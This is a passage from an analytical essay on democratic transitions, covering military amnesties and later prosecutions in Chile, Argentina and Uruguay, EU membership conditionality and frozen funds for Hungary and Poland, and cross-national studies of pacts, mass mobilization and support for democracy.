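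President Aylwin had promised to repeal the amnesty but lacked the votes in the Senate. He set up a truth commission instead, which in February 1991 reported 2,279 deaths and disappearances. It did not name the perpetrators, but it sent its evidence to the courts. Aylwin then urged the Supreme Court to let judges investigate each crime before applying the amnesty, because they could not otherwise know whom or what they were pardoning. At first most judges ignored this argument. In the 1990s courts convicted the former secret police chief, Manuel Contreras, for Letelier's murder, and several policemen for murders committed in 1985, after the period the amnesty covered.

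Judges also came to treat an unsolved disappearance as a continuing crime, as Dino later proposed in Brazil. They classed it as kidnapping, which the amnesty did not cover. Chile's Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in July 1999 in the case of the "Caravan of Death", a military squad that had executed prisoners across Chile in 1973. Oddly, this meant that someone who had hidden a body lost the protection that the amnesty could still give to someone who had left one to be found.

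By then Pinochet was under arrest in London, where British police had detained him on 16 October 1998 on a warrant from the Spanish judge Baltasar Garzón. Britain's highest court ruled that a former head of state had no immunity for torture, but limited the case to acts after late 1988. The British government sent Pinochet home in March 2000 because of his health. In Chile, the Supreme Court removed his immunity as a senator and a judge charged him, but the courts halted that case on the ground of dementia. He was facing further charges when he died in December 2006, and no court had convicted him.

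Pinochet's arrest in London probably sped up a change that had already begun in Chile. A Chilean judge had been investigating him since January 1998, and a judicial reform had begun to replace the Supreme Court justices of his era. The arrest also showed that prosecuting him would not bring the army onto the streets.

In 2006 the Inter-American Court ruled that Chile could not apply the amnesty to crimes against humanity, and the Supreme Court soon adopted that position. Chilean courts have since convicted hundreds of former agents. For several years, however, the Supreme Court reduced many sentences because so much time had passed since the crimes, and some of those convicted never went to prison. In June 2025 President Boric announced that Punta Peuco, a special prison for these convicts, would become an ordinary one.

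### How long the bargaining power lasted

| | Argentina | Uruguay | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military's position at exit | Defeated and discredited | United and negotiating | United, with its own constitution in force |
| Main source of immunity | Laws and pardons, 1986–1990 | Law of an elected parliament, 1986 | The junta's own decree, 1978 |
| First decade of democracy | Commanders convicted, then pardoned | No convictions | A few convictions for crimes outside the amnesty |
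| Third decade of democracy | Hundreds of convictions | A small number of convictions | Hundreds of convictions |

The outgoing rulers' strength predicts fairly well how much officers were punished in the first decade after the transition, but not in the third. Argentina's defeated military was the only one whose commanders went to prison soon after it left power, and even there officers won back by revolt much of what they had been unable to negotiate. Chile's military had bargained from the strongest position, but its officers later received far more convictions than Uruguay's.

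Immunity had depended on a threat from the military, which faded as the officers retired and their successors had less to fear from the courts. Victims' relatives kept filing cases, and international courts became less tolerant of amnesties. These changes do not explain why Chile went further than Uruguay. One reason may be the number of victims, since Chile's dictatorship killed over 3,000 people and Uruguay's about 200. Another may be that judges can more easily set aside a dictator's decree than a law that voters have twice declined to remove. Spain's amnesty fits this explanation, since a freely elected parliament passed it, but Brazil's does not, because it has protected nearly everyone even though the dictatorship's own Congress passed it.

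### What studies of many countries find

*Trials and Errors* (Snyder and Vinjamuri, 2003) defends bargained amnesty. It argues that "Justice does not lead; it follows", meaning that a country first needs a political deal and working institutions. The deal may have to give immunity to "spoilers", the paper's word for people strong enough to wreck a settlement. *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions* (Sikkink and Kim, 2009) replies that trials reduce later repression. *Does Transitional Justice Work?* (Olsen, Payne and Reiter, 2009) argues that trials and amnesties work only in combination. Researchers from these last two teams later collaborated on the study by Dancy and colleagues. In the table, repression and rights scores run from 0 to 8.

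| Study | Cases | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder and Vinjamuri | 32 civil wars, 1989–2003 | Trials helped end abuses only where spoilers were weak and courts already worked fairly well |
| Olsen and colleagues | 91 transitions, 1970–2004 | Trials plus amnesties, with or without a truth commission, went with better democracy and human rights scores, but no measure did so alone |
| Sikkink and Kim | 100 countries, 1980–2004 | Repression was 0.16 points lower at once after a first prosecution, and 0.32 points lower after five years |
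| Dancy and colleagues | 111 transitions in 89 countries, 1970–2010 | Ten prosecutions went with about 0.3 points more protection from state violence, and each amnesty with about 0.14 points more civil and political rights |

It is hard to tell whether trials reduce repression, mainly because secure democracies are more likely to hold them. A government that can safely prosecute generals probably has weak generals and independent courts, so it would have less repression even if trials had no effect. Worse abuses also create more demand for trials, which could make trials look less effective than they are.

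Snyder and Vinjamuri make this difficulty part of their argument when they write that trials "work best when they are needed least". They judge case by case whether peace came because of trials or despite them, rather than correcting for the difficulty statistically. Their count is inconclusive. Of nine successful cases, five involved a formal or de facto amnesty, and three combined trials with truth commissions but had no amnesty. They are also writing about civil wars, where an armed enemy can resume fighting, which was not the situation in Uruguay or Chile.

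Olsen and colleagues report taking measures against selection bias, and their analysis of outcomes includes regional variables and adjusts the margins of error for countries with several transitions. These steps do little to separate the effect of trials from the effect of being a secure democracy. Another problem is that their Latin American comparison measures change from the year before a transition to ten years after it, so trials that began later, as in Uruguay, cannot have caused the improvement. Still, their account of negotiated exits, in which an amnesty secures the transition and trials follow once institutions are stronger, describes Chile well. Olsen, Payne and Reiter's *The Justice Balance* (2010) recommends this sequence. But if officers expect the amnesty to be temporary, it gives them less reason to leave. Snyder and Vinjamuri similarly thought that Argentina's annulment of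 its amnesty laws and Pinochet's arrest weakened the credibility of amnesties elsewhere.

Sikkink and Kim test the link between prosecutions and repression in three ways. They first control for democracy, wealth, war and past repression, and then compare each country with itself over time. Third, they predict prosecutions from factors such as legal tradition and trials in neighbouring countries, and test whether the predicted prosecutions go with less repression. All three methods link prosecutions to less repression. The third is convincing only if some of those factors affect repression solely by making prosecutions more likely. Trials in neighbouring countries may not meet this condition, because Sikkink and Kim find that such trials deter abuses across borders. Their measure of prosecutions is also crude. A country scores one for any year with at least one prosecution, so Argentina in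 2008, with over 200 cases in progress, counts the same as a country with one policeman on trial.

Dancy and colleagues have the strongest design. They compare each country with itself over time and match cases by earlier human rights record, trials in the region, judicial independence and whether the old regime ended in rupture. They estimate that omitted factors would erase the results only if they influenced selection several times as much as the included ones. They also find no sign that trials and amnesties reinforce each other, contrary to what three of them argued in 2009. Their finding that more amnesties are associated with better civil rights is harder to interpret, because several of the eight amnesties they count in Argentina between 1983 and 1990 were attempts to satisfy officers whom the previous one had not satisfied.

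Vinjamuri (2017) observes that efforts to prosecute went ahead even though she, Snyder and Huntington had warned of a backlash. Dancy and colleagues find no significant link between new prosecutions and mass killings of civilians soon afterwards. But their measure counts only violence that kills at least 25 people in a year, so it would miss revolts like Argentina's, which killed few people but still changed the law.

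## European membership as an outside guarantee

The amnesties in Argentina, Uruguay and Chile were only as secure as the domestic forces behind them. New democracies in Europe could also tie their promises to an outside body, the European Community, which became part of the European Union (EU) in 1993.

Membership can ease the commitment problem by penalizing broken promises. In the earlier example of a country that produces 100 a year, a democratic majority that has accepted a 50–50 split could later take 70, a gain of 20. If it would then lose trade and aid worth 25 a year, it has a reason to keep its word, so the rich have more reason to trust it. The country could also lose this trade and aid after a coup, which would turn business owners against the officers who led it. Membership also gives the opposition an outside standard, so it can accuse a government of risking the country's place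 in Europe.

The European Community had limited formal power to guarantee democracy or private property in its member states. Until 1999 its treaties had no procedure for suspending a member that stopped being a democracy. They also let each country decide who owned its industries, and Portugal joined while its constitution still declared the nationalizations of 1975 irreversible. Property owners gained only indirect protection, mainly from rules on trade, competition and subsidies that made a state-run economy harder to sustain.

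### Greece, Portugal and Spain

The Community's founding treaty let any European state apply and did not mention democracy. In January 1962 a report to the European Parliament argued that only democracies should be able to join. When Franco's government asked for an association the following month, the Community merely acknowledged the letter. Spanish officials had already concluded that membership would require political changes their government would not accept. The democracy requirement kept Spain out under Franco but did not lead him to democratize, and in 1970 his government settled for a trade agreement.

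Greece had been an associate of the European Community since 1962. After colonels seized power in April 1967, the Community withheld loans but kept the tariff cuts, and the dictatorship lasted seven years. It fell after backing a coup in Cyprus in July 1974, which led Turkey to invade the island. With war looming and the army unprepared, senior commanders handed power to civilians, who recalled Konstantinos Karamanlis, a conservative former prime minister, from Paris. Karamanlis legalized the Communists and won the November election with 54 per cent of the vote. In December, 69 per cent of voters chose to abolish the monarchy, and in 1975 courts convicted the junta's leaders.

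Karamanlis applied for membership that June, partly to protect the new democracy. The European Commission, the Community's executive, thought the Greek economy was not ready and proposed a preparatory period, but the member governments overruled it.

| Country | Application | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | June 1975 | January 1981 |
| Portugal | March 1977 | January 1986 |
| Spain | July 1977 | January 1986 |
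| Hungary | March 1994 | May 2004 |
| Poland | April 1994 | May 2004 |
| Slovakia | June 1995 | May 2004 |
| Romania | June 1995 | January 2007 |
| Bulgaria | December 1995 | January 2007 |
| Czech Republic | January 1996 | May 2004 |

Western Europeans also gave money and advice. Portugal's Socialists founded their party in West Germany in 1973, and the West German Social Democrats supported them and the Spanish Socialists. In July 1975, with radicals leading Portugal's government, the Community's leaders declared that they could support only a pluralist democracy. They approved emergency loans in October, after the officers had removed Vasco Gonçalves. The timing is consistent with aid being used as an incentive, but the loans came too late to explain his removal, which owed more to the April election and the split among the officers.

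The clearest change of behaviour came in Greece. The Socialist leader Andreas Papandreou had opposed membership and promised a referendum on it. After winning the election of October 1981, he kept Greece in and bargained for more money. Even this change has a partly domestic explanation, because only the president could call a referendum and Karamanlis now held that office.

In Spain, the prospect of membership did not deter the coup plotters of February 1981, who struck two years into the accession talks. In March, the European Parliament asked for faster negotiations to stabilize Spanish democracy. The talks slowed again that summer, when France demanded that Spain commit to introducing value-added tax, and Spain waited nearly five more years to join.

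O'Donnell and Schmitter concluded that "domestic factors play a predominant role in the transition". This seems right about how these dictatorships ended. Wars abroad weakened the regimes in Greece and Portugal, but the Community had nothing to do with those wars. Their conclusion also seems right about most of the founding terms, since Spain had completed its amnesty, the Moncloa Pacts and its constitution before accession talks opened in February 1979. Membership more plausibly explains why the terms lasted. But every large Spanish party already wanted to join, so it is hard to tell whether the prospect of membership restrained any of them.

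### The Copenhagen criteria and the eastern candidates

In June 1993, at a summit in Copenhagen, the member governments agreed that eastern countries could join if they met three criteria:

- stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities
- a market economy able to withstand competition within the EU
- the ability to take on the obligations of membership, including the whole body of EU law

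According to Vachudova's *The Leverage of International Institutions on Democratizing States* (2001), the body of EU law that candidate countries had to adopt ran to some 80,000 pages, and they could negotiate only over how long they had to adopt parts of it. The EU also judged candidates by a standard on minority rights that it did not enforce on its own members. Neither party leaders nor crowds in the candidate countries had much say over these terms, although Vachudova estimates that most observers thought about three-quarters of the required reforms were necessary anyway.

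Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, explain the adoption of EU rules with an "external incentives model". The EU offers a reward for meeting its conditions, and a government complies if the reward is worth more to it than compliance costs. Large, early rewards and clear conditions make compliance more likely. The government must also believe both the promise to pay if it complies and the threat to withhold payment if it does not. One can write the core of the model as an inequality, in which a government complies if

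(p − q) × B > C

B is the value of the reward, and C is the value of what a government loses by complying, including any loss of power. A government that complies receives the reward with probability p, and one that does not comply receives it with probability q. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | p | q | B | C | (p − q) × B | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate that believes the offer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 100 | 30 | 70 | Yes |
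| Candidate whose rulers would lose power by complying | 0.8 | 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 70 | No |
| Candidate that doubts the offer | 0.2 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 20 | No |
| Member that keeps its benefits whatever it does | 1 | 1 | 100 | 30 | 0 | No |

Turkey and Macedonia had reason to doubt that the EU would admit them. Most EU citizens opposed Turkish membership even if Turkey met the conditions, and Greece blocked Macedonia in a dispute over its name. In *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2017), Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report that democracy in both countries improved at first, then declined once membership looked remote.

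Vachudova's comparison helps explain why complying with the EU's conditions was harder for some governments than for others. Poland, Hungary and the Czech lands had strong oppositions in 1989, and former dissidents began reforms that suited the EU before it had set any conditions. Slovakia, Bulgaria and Romania had weak oppositions, and their rulers relied on ethnic nationalism and corrupt privatization, which the EU's conditions would have ended. Wealth does not explain the difference, since Poland was poorer per head than Bulgaria or Slovakia in 1989.

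Until 1994 the EU had only "passive leverage", the attraction of membership, which changed little in the second group. From 1995 it added "active leverage" by publicly judging candidates and threatening to leave some behind. Its formal protests to Slovakia in 1995, 1996 and 1997 deterred Vladimír Mečiar's government from expelling a party from parliament, but did not change how the government generally ruled. Vachudova argues that the EU had more influence on the opposition parties, which became more moderate and campaigned on a return to Europe. These parties won elections in Romania in 1996, Bulgaria in 1997 and Slovakia in 1998.

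Bulgaria's economic collapse in the winter of 1996–97 could explain its election result without the EU, and Romania's economy was also deteriorating. Slovakia is better evidence of EU influence, but Mečiar's party still finished first there, with 27 per cent of the vote. It lost office because its four rivals, with 93 of the 150 seats, agreed to govern together. The prospect of membership may therefore have done more to unite the opposition than to change how people voted. Spaventa (2007), reviewing Vachudova's later book, complains that it never clearly defines active leverage, which makes the argument harder to test.

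Vachudova suggested a further test of whether Romania's old ruling party would return to its former methods after winning the election of late 2000. The party continued the accession talks and completed them in 2004, which supports the view that the incentive of membership could change a party that had once resisted it.

### What the EU can do to a member

The incentives model implies that compliance should worsen after entry, because a government can no longer lose the main reward. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier find that this did not happen with single-market law. Between 2008 and 2015, most new members received fewer formal warnings than most old ones, with Poland the main exception. The prediction was more accurate for democracy. Romania's government backed down after breaking the rules to impeach an unpopular president, but it had little to lose by doing so, whereas the governments of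 Hungary and Poland depended on practices the EU wanted them to give up. Even when the EU won a case against Hungary over the forced retirement of judges, the government compensated the judges instead of reinstating them.

Article 7 of the EU treaty allows the member governments to suspend a country's voting rights for a "serious and persistent" breach of democratic values. Every government except the accused must first agree that the breach exists. The Commission began proceedings against Poland in December 2017 and Parliament began them against Hungary in September 2018, but each country promised to protect the other. Finding a risk of a breach requires only four-fifths of the governments to agree, but they never voted on that either.

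The EU found it easier to withhold money. Under a regulation in force since 2021, a qualified majority of governments can suspend payments to a member state whose breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget, so a single ally cannot block the decision. The EU used this regulation only against Hungary. It withheld money from Poland, and more from Hungary, through conditions attached to particular funds.

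| Country | Money withheld | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Up to €137 billion in recovery and cohesion funds | Commission cleared it in February 2024 |
| Hungary | About €10.2 billion in cohesion funds | Commission cleared it in December 2023, under Orbán |
| Hungary | About €6.3 billion in cohesion funds, under the 2021 regulation | Governments released €4.2 billion in October 2026 |
| Hungary | About €10 billion in recovery funds | Hungary announced in August 2026 that it had met the conditions |

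(Cohesion funds pay for development in poorer regions, and recovery funds were a response to the pandemic.)

Poland got access to its EU funds two months after Donald Tusk took office, based on a plan to restore judicial independence. The Commission closed the Article 7 case in May 2024. The president's veto still protected most of Law and Justice's changes to the courts, so the EU had in effect rewarded a change of government before the institutions changed. This was understandable, but it weakened the condition that Poland restore judicial independence to receive the money.

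The Commission also weakened its threat against Hungary when it unfroze €10.2 billion in December 2023. Orbán's government had passed some judicial reforms, but the decision came a day before a summit at which he could have blocked membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the decision.

Péter Magyar made recovering the frozen EU funds a central promise of his 2026 campaign, much as the Slovak opposition had campaigned on Europe in 1998. The freeze may have helped him, but so may Hungary's economy, which had barely grown for three years. In May he and the Commission agreed on terms for releasing €16.4 billion. *What Hungary must do to receive EU funds frozen under Orban* (Gaal, 2026) reports that Hungary had to meet 27 binding conditions by 31 August. The negotiators dropped changes to pensions and taxes for lack of time, and Julia Pocze, a legal expert,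 told Gaal that there would also be no time for the public consultation Magyar's party had promised.

By the deadline, parliament had passed more than 100 laws, and the minister responsible announced that Hungary had met every condition for the recovery money (Xinhua, *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds*, 2026). In October the member governments lifted the measures they had imposed in 2022 (Xinhua, *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds*, 2026). Hungary had probably lost most of the remaining €2.1 billion for good, because suspended money expires if a country cannot use it in time. About €1 billion had expired at the end of 2024 alone.

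The Article 7 case against Hungary is still open. The EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* argues that the country no longer breaches EU values. The group, the largest in the European Parliament, has a partisan interest, since Magyar's party belongs to it, as Orbán's did until 2021. In September 2026 it looked as if Parliament might end the case early in 2027 (tportal's *Orban otišao, a pada i najteža mjera EU-a protiv Mađarske*, 2026). But Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reported on 7 December that Socialist members want more reforms first, and that the question has become linked to negotiations over Parliament's leading posts.

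### Weaker anchors in Latin America

Latin America's new democracies had no comparable bloc to join. In 1991 the Organization of American States (OAS) agreed to meet within ten days of a coup in any member state. When Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed congress the following year, diplomatic pressure led him to hold elections for a new one, but he stayed in power until 2000. The OAS suspended Honduras after a coup in 2009, but the coup government remained in office until its successor took over.

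The trade bloc Mercosur has had more to offer, at least to small members. In April 1996 its governments and the United States backed Paraguay's president against a rebellious general, Lino Oviedo, who gave way. Mercosur adopted a formal democracy clause in 1998 and used it against Venezuela in 2017, but that country's rulers did not change course. These bodies can make an open coup riskier, but they have no large development funds to withhold from a government that gradually takes over the courts. Chile's outgoing rulers had no outside body to reassure them and relied on guarantees in their own constitution, though the army was strong enough that it might have demanded them anyway.

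## What comparisons of many countries show

Spain had so many advantages in 1977 that nobody can tell from its history alone how much the pacts contributed. Larger samples should help, because some countries had a pact without Spain's wealth, and others had strikes without a pact. Researchers have used such samples to study how countries get to democracy, whether it lasts, and how good it is. A pact or a strike wave may help with one of these and not another, so results that seem to conflict are often compatible.

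### Getting to democracy

Most early writing on pacts was about successful ones. A 2022 comparative study also includes failures. It covers 45 attempts since 1974 in which rulers in a major crisis opened talks with the opposition and held at least one round. It leaves out talks about ending a civil war or gaining independence, and any that a foreign power directed. Twenty-nine of the attempts, almost two-thirds, led to democracy, which is a respectable rate but lower than books about Spain and Poland would suggest. Seven produced a pact but no democracy, and nine collapsed because one side did not keep its promises.

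The study looks for conditions, alone or in combination, that were nearly always followed by democracy. The clearest was the presence of a trade union at the talks.

| | Attempts | Led to democracy | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trade union took part | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| No trade union took part | 29 | 13 | 16 |

If unions made no difference, the chance of all 16 being among the successes would be only about 1 in 10,000. The study's explanation is that unions can make both threats and promises believable. A strike damages the economy and is harder to repress than a street protest. A union also has a chain of command and experience of bargaining with the state, and it will probably still exist after the first election, when many new parties have vanished. These traits make it the kind of partner Przeworski's softliners need.

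The Catholic Church took part in 13 of the talks, but those in Congo and Ivory Coast failed. Talks without a union succeeded mostly where a party or the military ran the old regime and the opposition had either the Church or a well-established party on its side. The two routes together account for about 69 per cent of the democratic outcomes.

The unions in the sample had survived a dictatorship and organized major strikes, so their presence at the talks may mainly indicate that the opposition was strong. Some other favourable condition was also present whenever they negotiated. The results therefore do not show that inviting a union would have rescued the talks that failed. Still, the finding counts somewhat against the view that pacts work best when leaders negotiate them privately, since the most reliable pacts included an organization of ordinary workers.

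The effect of mass mobilization has varied much more. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a campaign for democracy raised the chance of a transition in non-democracies from 1900 to 2019. They counted campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, and transitions that occurred during the campaign or in the next two years. A transition meant crossing 0.4 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. The index comes from V-Dem, a project in which experts rate each country's political institutions. The model controlled for income, population and how long the country had been under autocratic rule.

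Over the whole period, mobilization made transitions more likely, as most earlier studies had found. But when Dahl and colleagues let the effect vary by year, it became clear only in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000 and was no longer detectable by about 2014. Letting the effect vary improved the model by 17 points on the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for complexity. Doing the same for any other variable improved the model by at most 5 points.

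A few famous cases do not explain the pattern. In simulations, the peak flattened noticeably only when more than 20 successful campaigns from the peak years were changed to failures. The recent decline is less certain, because about 10 more successes after 2010 would substantially weaken it.

Before the 1980s, dictators were more likely to fall after large protests and, from 1945, more likely to face coup attempts, but democracy rarely followed. Since about 2010, protest has not been clearly associated even with a dictator's fall.

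Dahl and colleagues checked several explanations for this timing, and most did not fit. Campaigns were not larger, more socially diverse or better led in the successful decades than in the 2010s. Autocracies with mass protest were on average poorer than other autocracies in the 1980s and 1990s, so wealth does not explain the peak. Physical repression was lower in the 2010s than in the 1980s. Leaving out any one region, including Europe or the Middle East, hardly changed the result.

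Dahl and colleagues think a more promising explanation is the international setting and how it affected whether people inside the regime thought reform was worth the risk. As fear of communism declined, the United States became more willing to abandon friendly dictators, as it did Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986. Lenders sometimes asked African governments for political reform, and Kenya allowed competitive elections. By contrast, American officials avoided using the word "coup" when Egypt's army overthrew an elected president in 2013, and Chinese money has given some rulers an alternative to Western support. Dahl and colleagues offer these examples as suggestions and have not tested them.

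Much of the evidence that crowds bring democracy therefore comes from about thirty unusual years. Crowds may also have helped at other times. Estimates for earlier decades are imprecise because campaigns were rarer, and Portugal in 1974 shows that people in the streets can push a transition further even when soldiers start it. But movements today may not have the same chance of success as those in Poland and the Philippines in the 1980s.

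Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, doubts the assumption, common in theories of both bargaining and protest, that rulers who gave way understood what they were doing. He compiled 270 episodes of democratization between 1800 and 2015, wrote a synopsis of each from historical sources, and compared it with theories in which rulers democratize on purpose, such as Acemoglu and Robinson's. Between 22 and 39 per cent of the episodes, depending on how democratization is defined, probably fitted at least one of these theories. In 67 to 85 per cent, rulers trying to keep power probably made mistakes that helped bring about democracy.

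A mistake here means choosing a course with worse prospects than a feasible alternative, and Treisman lists ten kinds. Pinochet overestimated his popularity, Argentina's General Leopoldo Galtieri started a war and lost it, and Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions that were meant to strengthen the Soviet system but undermined it. Franco's circle entrusted the regime to Juan Carlos and Suárez, who dismantled it.

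Treisman counts Spain as democratization by mistake, even though its leaders later negotiated a pact, because the mistake came first. His percentages therefore suggest that rulers often negotiated after an earlier mistake, but they do not show that pacts were rare or unimportant. This pattern fits Mainwaring's examples of generals who expected to control a political opening and could not.

The study includes only cases where democratization occurred, so it cannot show that mistakes cause democratization. Autocrats who stay in power may make mistakes just as often, and Treisman makes no general causal claim. It is also hard to separate a mistake from a reasonable gamble that failed. By 1988 Pinochet's own constitution required the plebiscite, so his mistake was either accepting that timetable in 1980 or letting his opponents check the count. A research assistant who coded 14 randomly chosen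 episodes without seeing Treisman's results also classed 12 as mistakes, but both the assistant and Treisman knew how each episode had ended.

### Whether democracy lasts

Guo and Stradiotto's *Democratic Transitions* (2014) makes the strongest statistical case for negotiation. It sorts the regime changes of 1900 to 1999 into four modes. In a conversion, the rulers dominate the change. In a cooperative transition, government and opposition negotiate it. In a collapse, the old regime falls amid upheaval. In the fourth mode, a foreign power intervenes. Democracies that began with a cooperative transition lasted longer and scored higher on quality than the others.

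Kadivar's 2018 study seems to support the opposite conclusion. It follows 112 new democracies in 80 countries between 1960 and 2010, using survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of breakdown changes over time and what raises or lowers it. The longer an unarmed mobilization had lasted before the transition, the more likely the new democracy was to survive. Democracies that began without mass mobilization were more fragile, contrary to what Kadivar calls the elitist view.

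The two findings can both be true because they concern different stages of a transition. Guo and Stradiotto classify how the old regime ended, while Kadivar measures what people had been doing in the years before. Poland can count as a success for both theories, because its round table followed nearly nine years of conflict between Solidarity and the government. The real disagreement concerns pacts that leaders made without much pressure from below, and transitions in which a long mobilization ended without an agreement. Neither result directly shows which of those two is safer.

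South Africa, one of Kadivar's case studies, shows how mobilization can make a pact stronger. In August 1983 hundreds of civic associations, churches, student groups and unions formed the United Democratic Front to oppose a new constitution that gave the black majority no vote in parliament. A large union federation, the Congress of South African Trade Unions, formed in 1985. Their strikes, rent boycotts and consumer boycotts continued through repeated states of emergency. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalized the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and freed Nelson Mandela.

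Formal talks began in December 1991 and deadlocked the following May, partly over how large a majority should approve a new constitution. In June the ANC broke off negotiations after a massacre in the township of Boipatong and turned to marches and, in August, a two-day general strike. In September soldiers of the Ciskei homeland, a territory that apartheid law treated as a separate state, killed 28 marchers at Bisho. Each side had seen that it could hurt the other but not win outright, and less than three weeks after the killings Mandela and de Klerk signed an agreement that restarted the talks.

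South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 gave the old rulers substantial guarantees. A party with 5 per cent of the seats in the new assembly could join the cabinet, and one with 20 per cent could name a deputy president. Civil servants kept their pensions. An elected assembly would write the final constitution, but the text had to follow 34 principles that the negotiators had fixed beforehand, and a new Constitutional Court would check that it did. The ANC won the election of April 1994 with 63 per cent of the vote. De Klerk's National Party left the government in 1996, years before most of these protections were due to expire, and the new political system did not collapse.

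Kadivar argues that a long unarmed campaign helps because activists need an organization to sustain it. They have to choose leaders, raise money, settle disputes and replace people who go to prison. After the transition, the organization can supply the new government with experienced leaders, connect it to ordinary citizens and resist it when it abuses its power.

Cyril Ramaphosa's career illustrates the first of these benefits. He led the mineworkers' union in the 1980s, became the ANC's chief negotiator, and chaired the assembly that wrote the 1996 constitution. Veterans of the struggle also resisted the ANC once it governed. In 2002 the Treatment Action Campaign, which they had helped to found, won a Constitutional Court ruling that obliged the government to provide a drug that protects babies from HIV. Protests that last only a few weeks seldom leave behind comparable leaders or organizations.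 Egypt's president Hosni Mubarak fell after 18 days of protest in 2011, and the elected government that followed lasted barely a year.

But South Africa is an imperfect example. The ANC had an armed wing, and roughly 14,000 people died in political violence between 1990 and 1994. Sanctions, debt and the end of the Cold War also pushed the government to negotiate. The movement's strength also had a drawback, because it let the ANC govern without serious competition for thirty years. The party lost its majority in 2024, accepted the result and formed a coalition that included its main opponent.

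Other countries show that neither long mobilization nor a pact is essential to a democratic transition. Czechoslovakia's regime gave way within two weeks of the first large protests, and both successor states are still democracies. In *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship*, McFaul counted 28 states that had abandoned communism, only eight of which had become liberal democracies by about 2001. In several of those eight, the democrats had won decisively and had little need to compromise. The good record of cooperative transitions may therefore partly reflect the period before 1989.

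Kadivar's sample also contains only countries that became democracies, so it leaves out movements that held out for years and lost. This matters to anyone planning a campaign, because a long struggle may produce a sturdier democracy if it succeeds but also be more likely to fail.

### How good the democracy is

*Democratization During the Third Wave* (Haggard and Kaufman 2016) reviews research on the transitions to democracy that began in the mid-1970s. According to Treisman's summary of their own work, Haggard and Kaufman examined 78 transitions and 25 reversions to authoritarian rule between 1980 and 2008. About half of the transitions involved "distributive conflict", in which people mobilized over who should get what. In the other half, incumbents faced less of this pressure and presumably had more freedom to write rules that suited them. This matters because a democracy can survive for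 decades and still give voters little say over taxes, land or the army.

An average across all 78 transitions can show only so much, because it mixes countries where strikers forced concessions with countries where rulers moved early to avoid them. The split is also based on the conflict rather than the settlement, so a transition with distributive conflict could still end in a pact that shielded the wealthy.

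Albertus and Menaldo find that over two-thirds of the countries that have become democracies since the Second World War did so under a constitution written by the outgoing regime, as Chile did. On average, democracies that inherited such a constitution redistributed less through taxes and social spending, and their former rulers were more likely to escape punishment. Countries have often amended or replaced these constitutions later, and were more likely to do so once the old leaders had died.

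This is good evidence for Karl's worry about frozen democracy, with two qualifications. First, knowing who wrote a constitution gives only a rough idea of whom it protects. Czechoslovakia's democrats kept the Communist constitution in 1989 for convenience, and it did not protect the Communists. Second, elites strong enough to dictate a constitution might have blocked redistribution without one, by funding parties or moving their money abroad, so the constitution may reflect their power as much as it adds to it.

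Citizens' opinions are another measure of quality. *Winds of change* (Olar and Neundorf 2024) combined surveys from 1995 to 2015 with 487,765 respondents in 78 democracies. Respondents said how far they agreed that democracy is the best form of government, and the study converted their answers to a scale from 0 to 100. It compared people who were at least 15 when their country's dictatorship ended with people who were younger or had always lived in a democracy.

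They classified transitions by the event that ended the dictatorship. They called a transition citizen-centred if that event was an election or a popular uprising (36 countries), and elite-centred if it was a pact among elites, a coup or a rebel victory (14 countries). The other 28 countries had been democracies since at least 1946. The table gives the estimated difference in support, in points out of 100, after allowing for age, education, income, corruption and similar factors.

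| People who lived through | Compared with younger people and those in established democracies | Compared only with younger people in countries that had a transition |
|---|---|---|
| An elite-centred transition | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| A citizen-centred transition | +0.1 (no clear difference) | +0.9 |

Age complicates these comparisons, because everyone who experienced a transition is older than those who were too young for it. Olar and Neundorf therefore also compared people who had experienced a transition with people of similar ages in established democracies. After both kinds of transition, people were less supportive than those who had always lived in a democracy, and the gap was larger after elite-centred transitions. Lower support after elite-centred transitions is thus the more consistent result, while the benefit of citizen-centred transitions depends on the comparison group.

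Their explanation is that people value a democracy more if they helped to create it, and expect less from one that leaders arranged without them. That is plausible, but the differences are very small on a scale where the average answer was around 75. Support was stronger where corruption was lower and incomes were higher, however the dictatorship had ended. Governing well can probably help the reputation of a government that inherits an elite-led transition more than the transition hurt it.

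The elite-centred group is also too mixed to serve as a test of pacts. It includes Spain, countries where rebels won a civil war, and Russia, where the change followed Gorbachev's reforms. The researchers class most of the 1989 transitions in Eastern Europe as citizen-centred, although several involved round-table talks. The elite-centred group has only 14 countries, so a few with unhappy respondents could account for much of the difference. The surveys also cover only countries that were democracies at the time, which leaves out people whose new democracy had already collapsed.

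### Problems the studies share

Researchers have to put each transition in one category, but the interesting cases are hard to classify, as Huntington's disagreement with Munck and Leff over Chile shows. Most of the literature classifies Spain as a pact, Olar and Neundorf as an elite-centred transition, and Treisman as democratization by mistake. None of these labels is wrong, but reclassifying a few countries can change the result when a category has only 14 members. The 2022 study of pacts had to make similar choices. It treated Albania in 1997, Ukraine in 2004 and 2014, and Kenya in 2008 as hybrid regimes, although all of them were coded as democracies in the dataset it used.

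Researchers also disagree about when a country has become a democracy. Some require free elections and votes for most men, while others look for a large rise on a numerical scale, from any starting point. Treisman applied eight such definitions and found between 51 and 183 democratizations since 1800, depending on the definition. The datasets also contained clear errors, since 46 of the 316 episodes they first produced did not coincide with any democratic reform he could identify. His main conclusion held under all eight definitions, which makes it more trustworthy than a result tested under only one.

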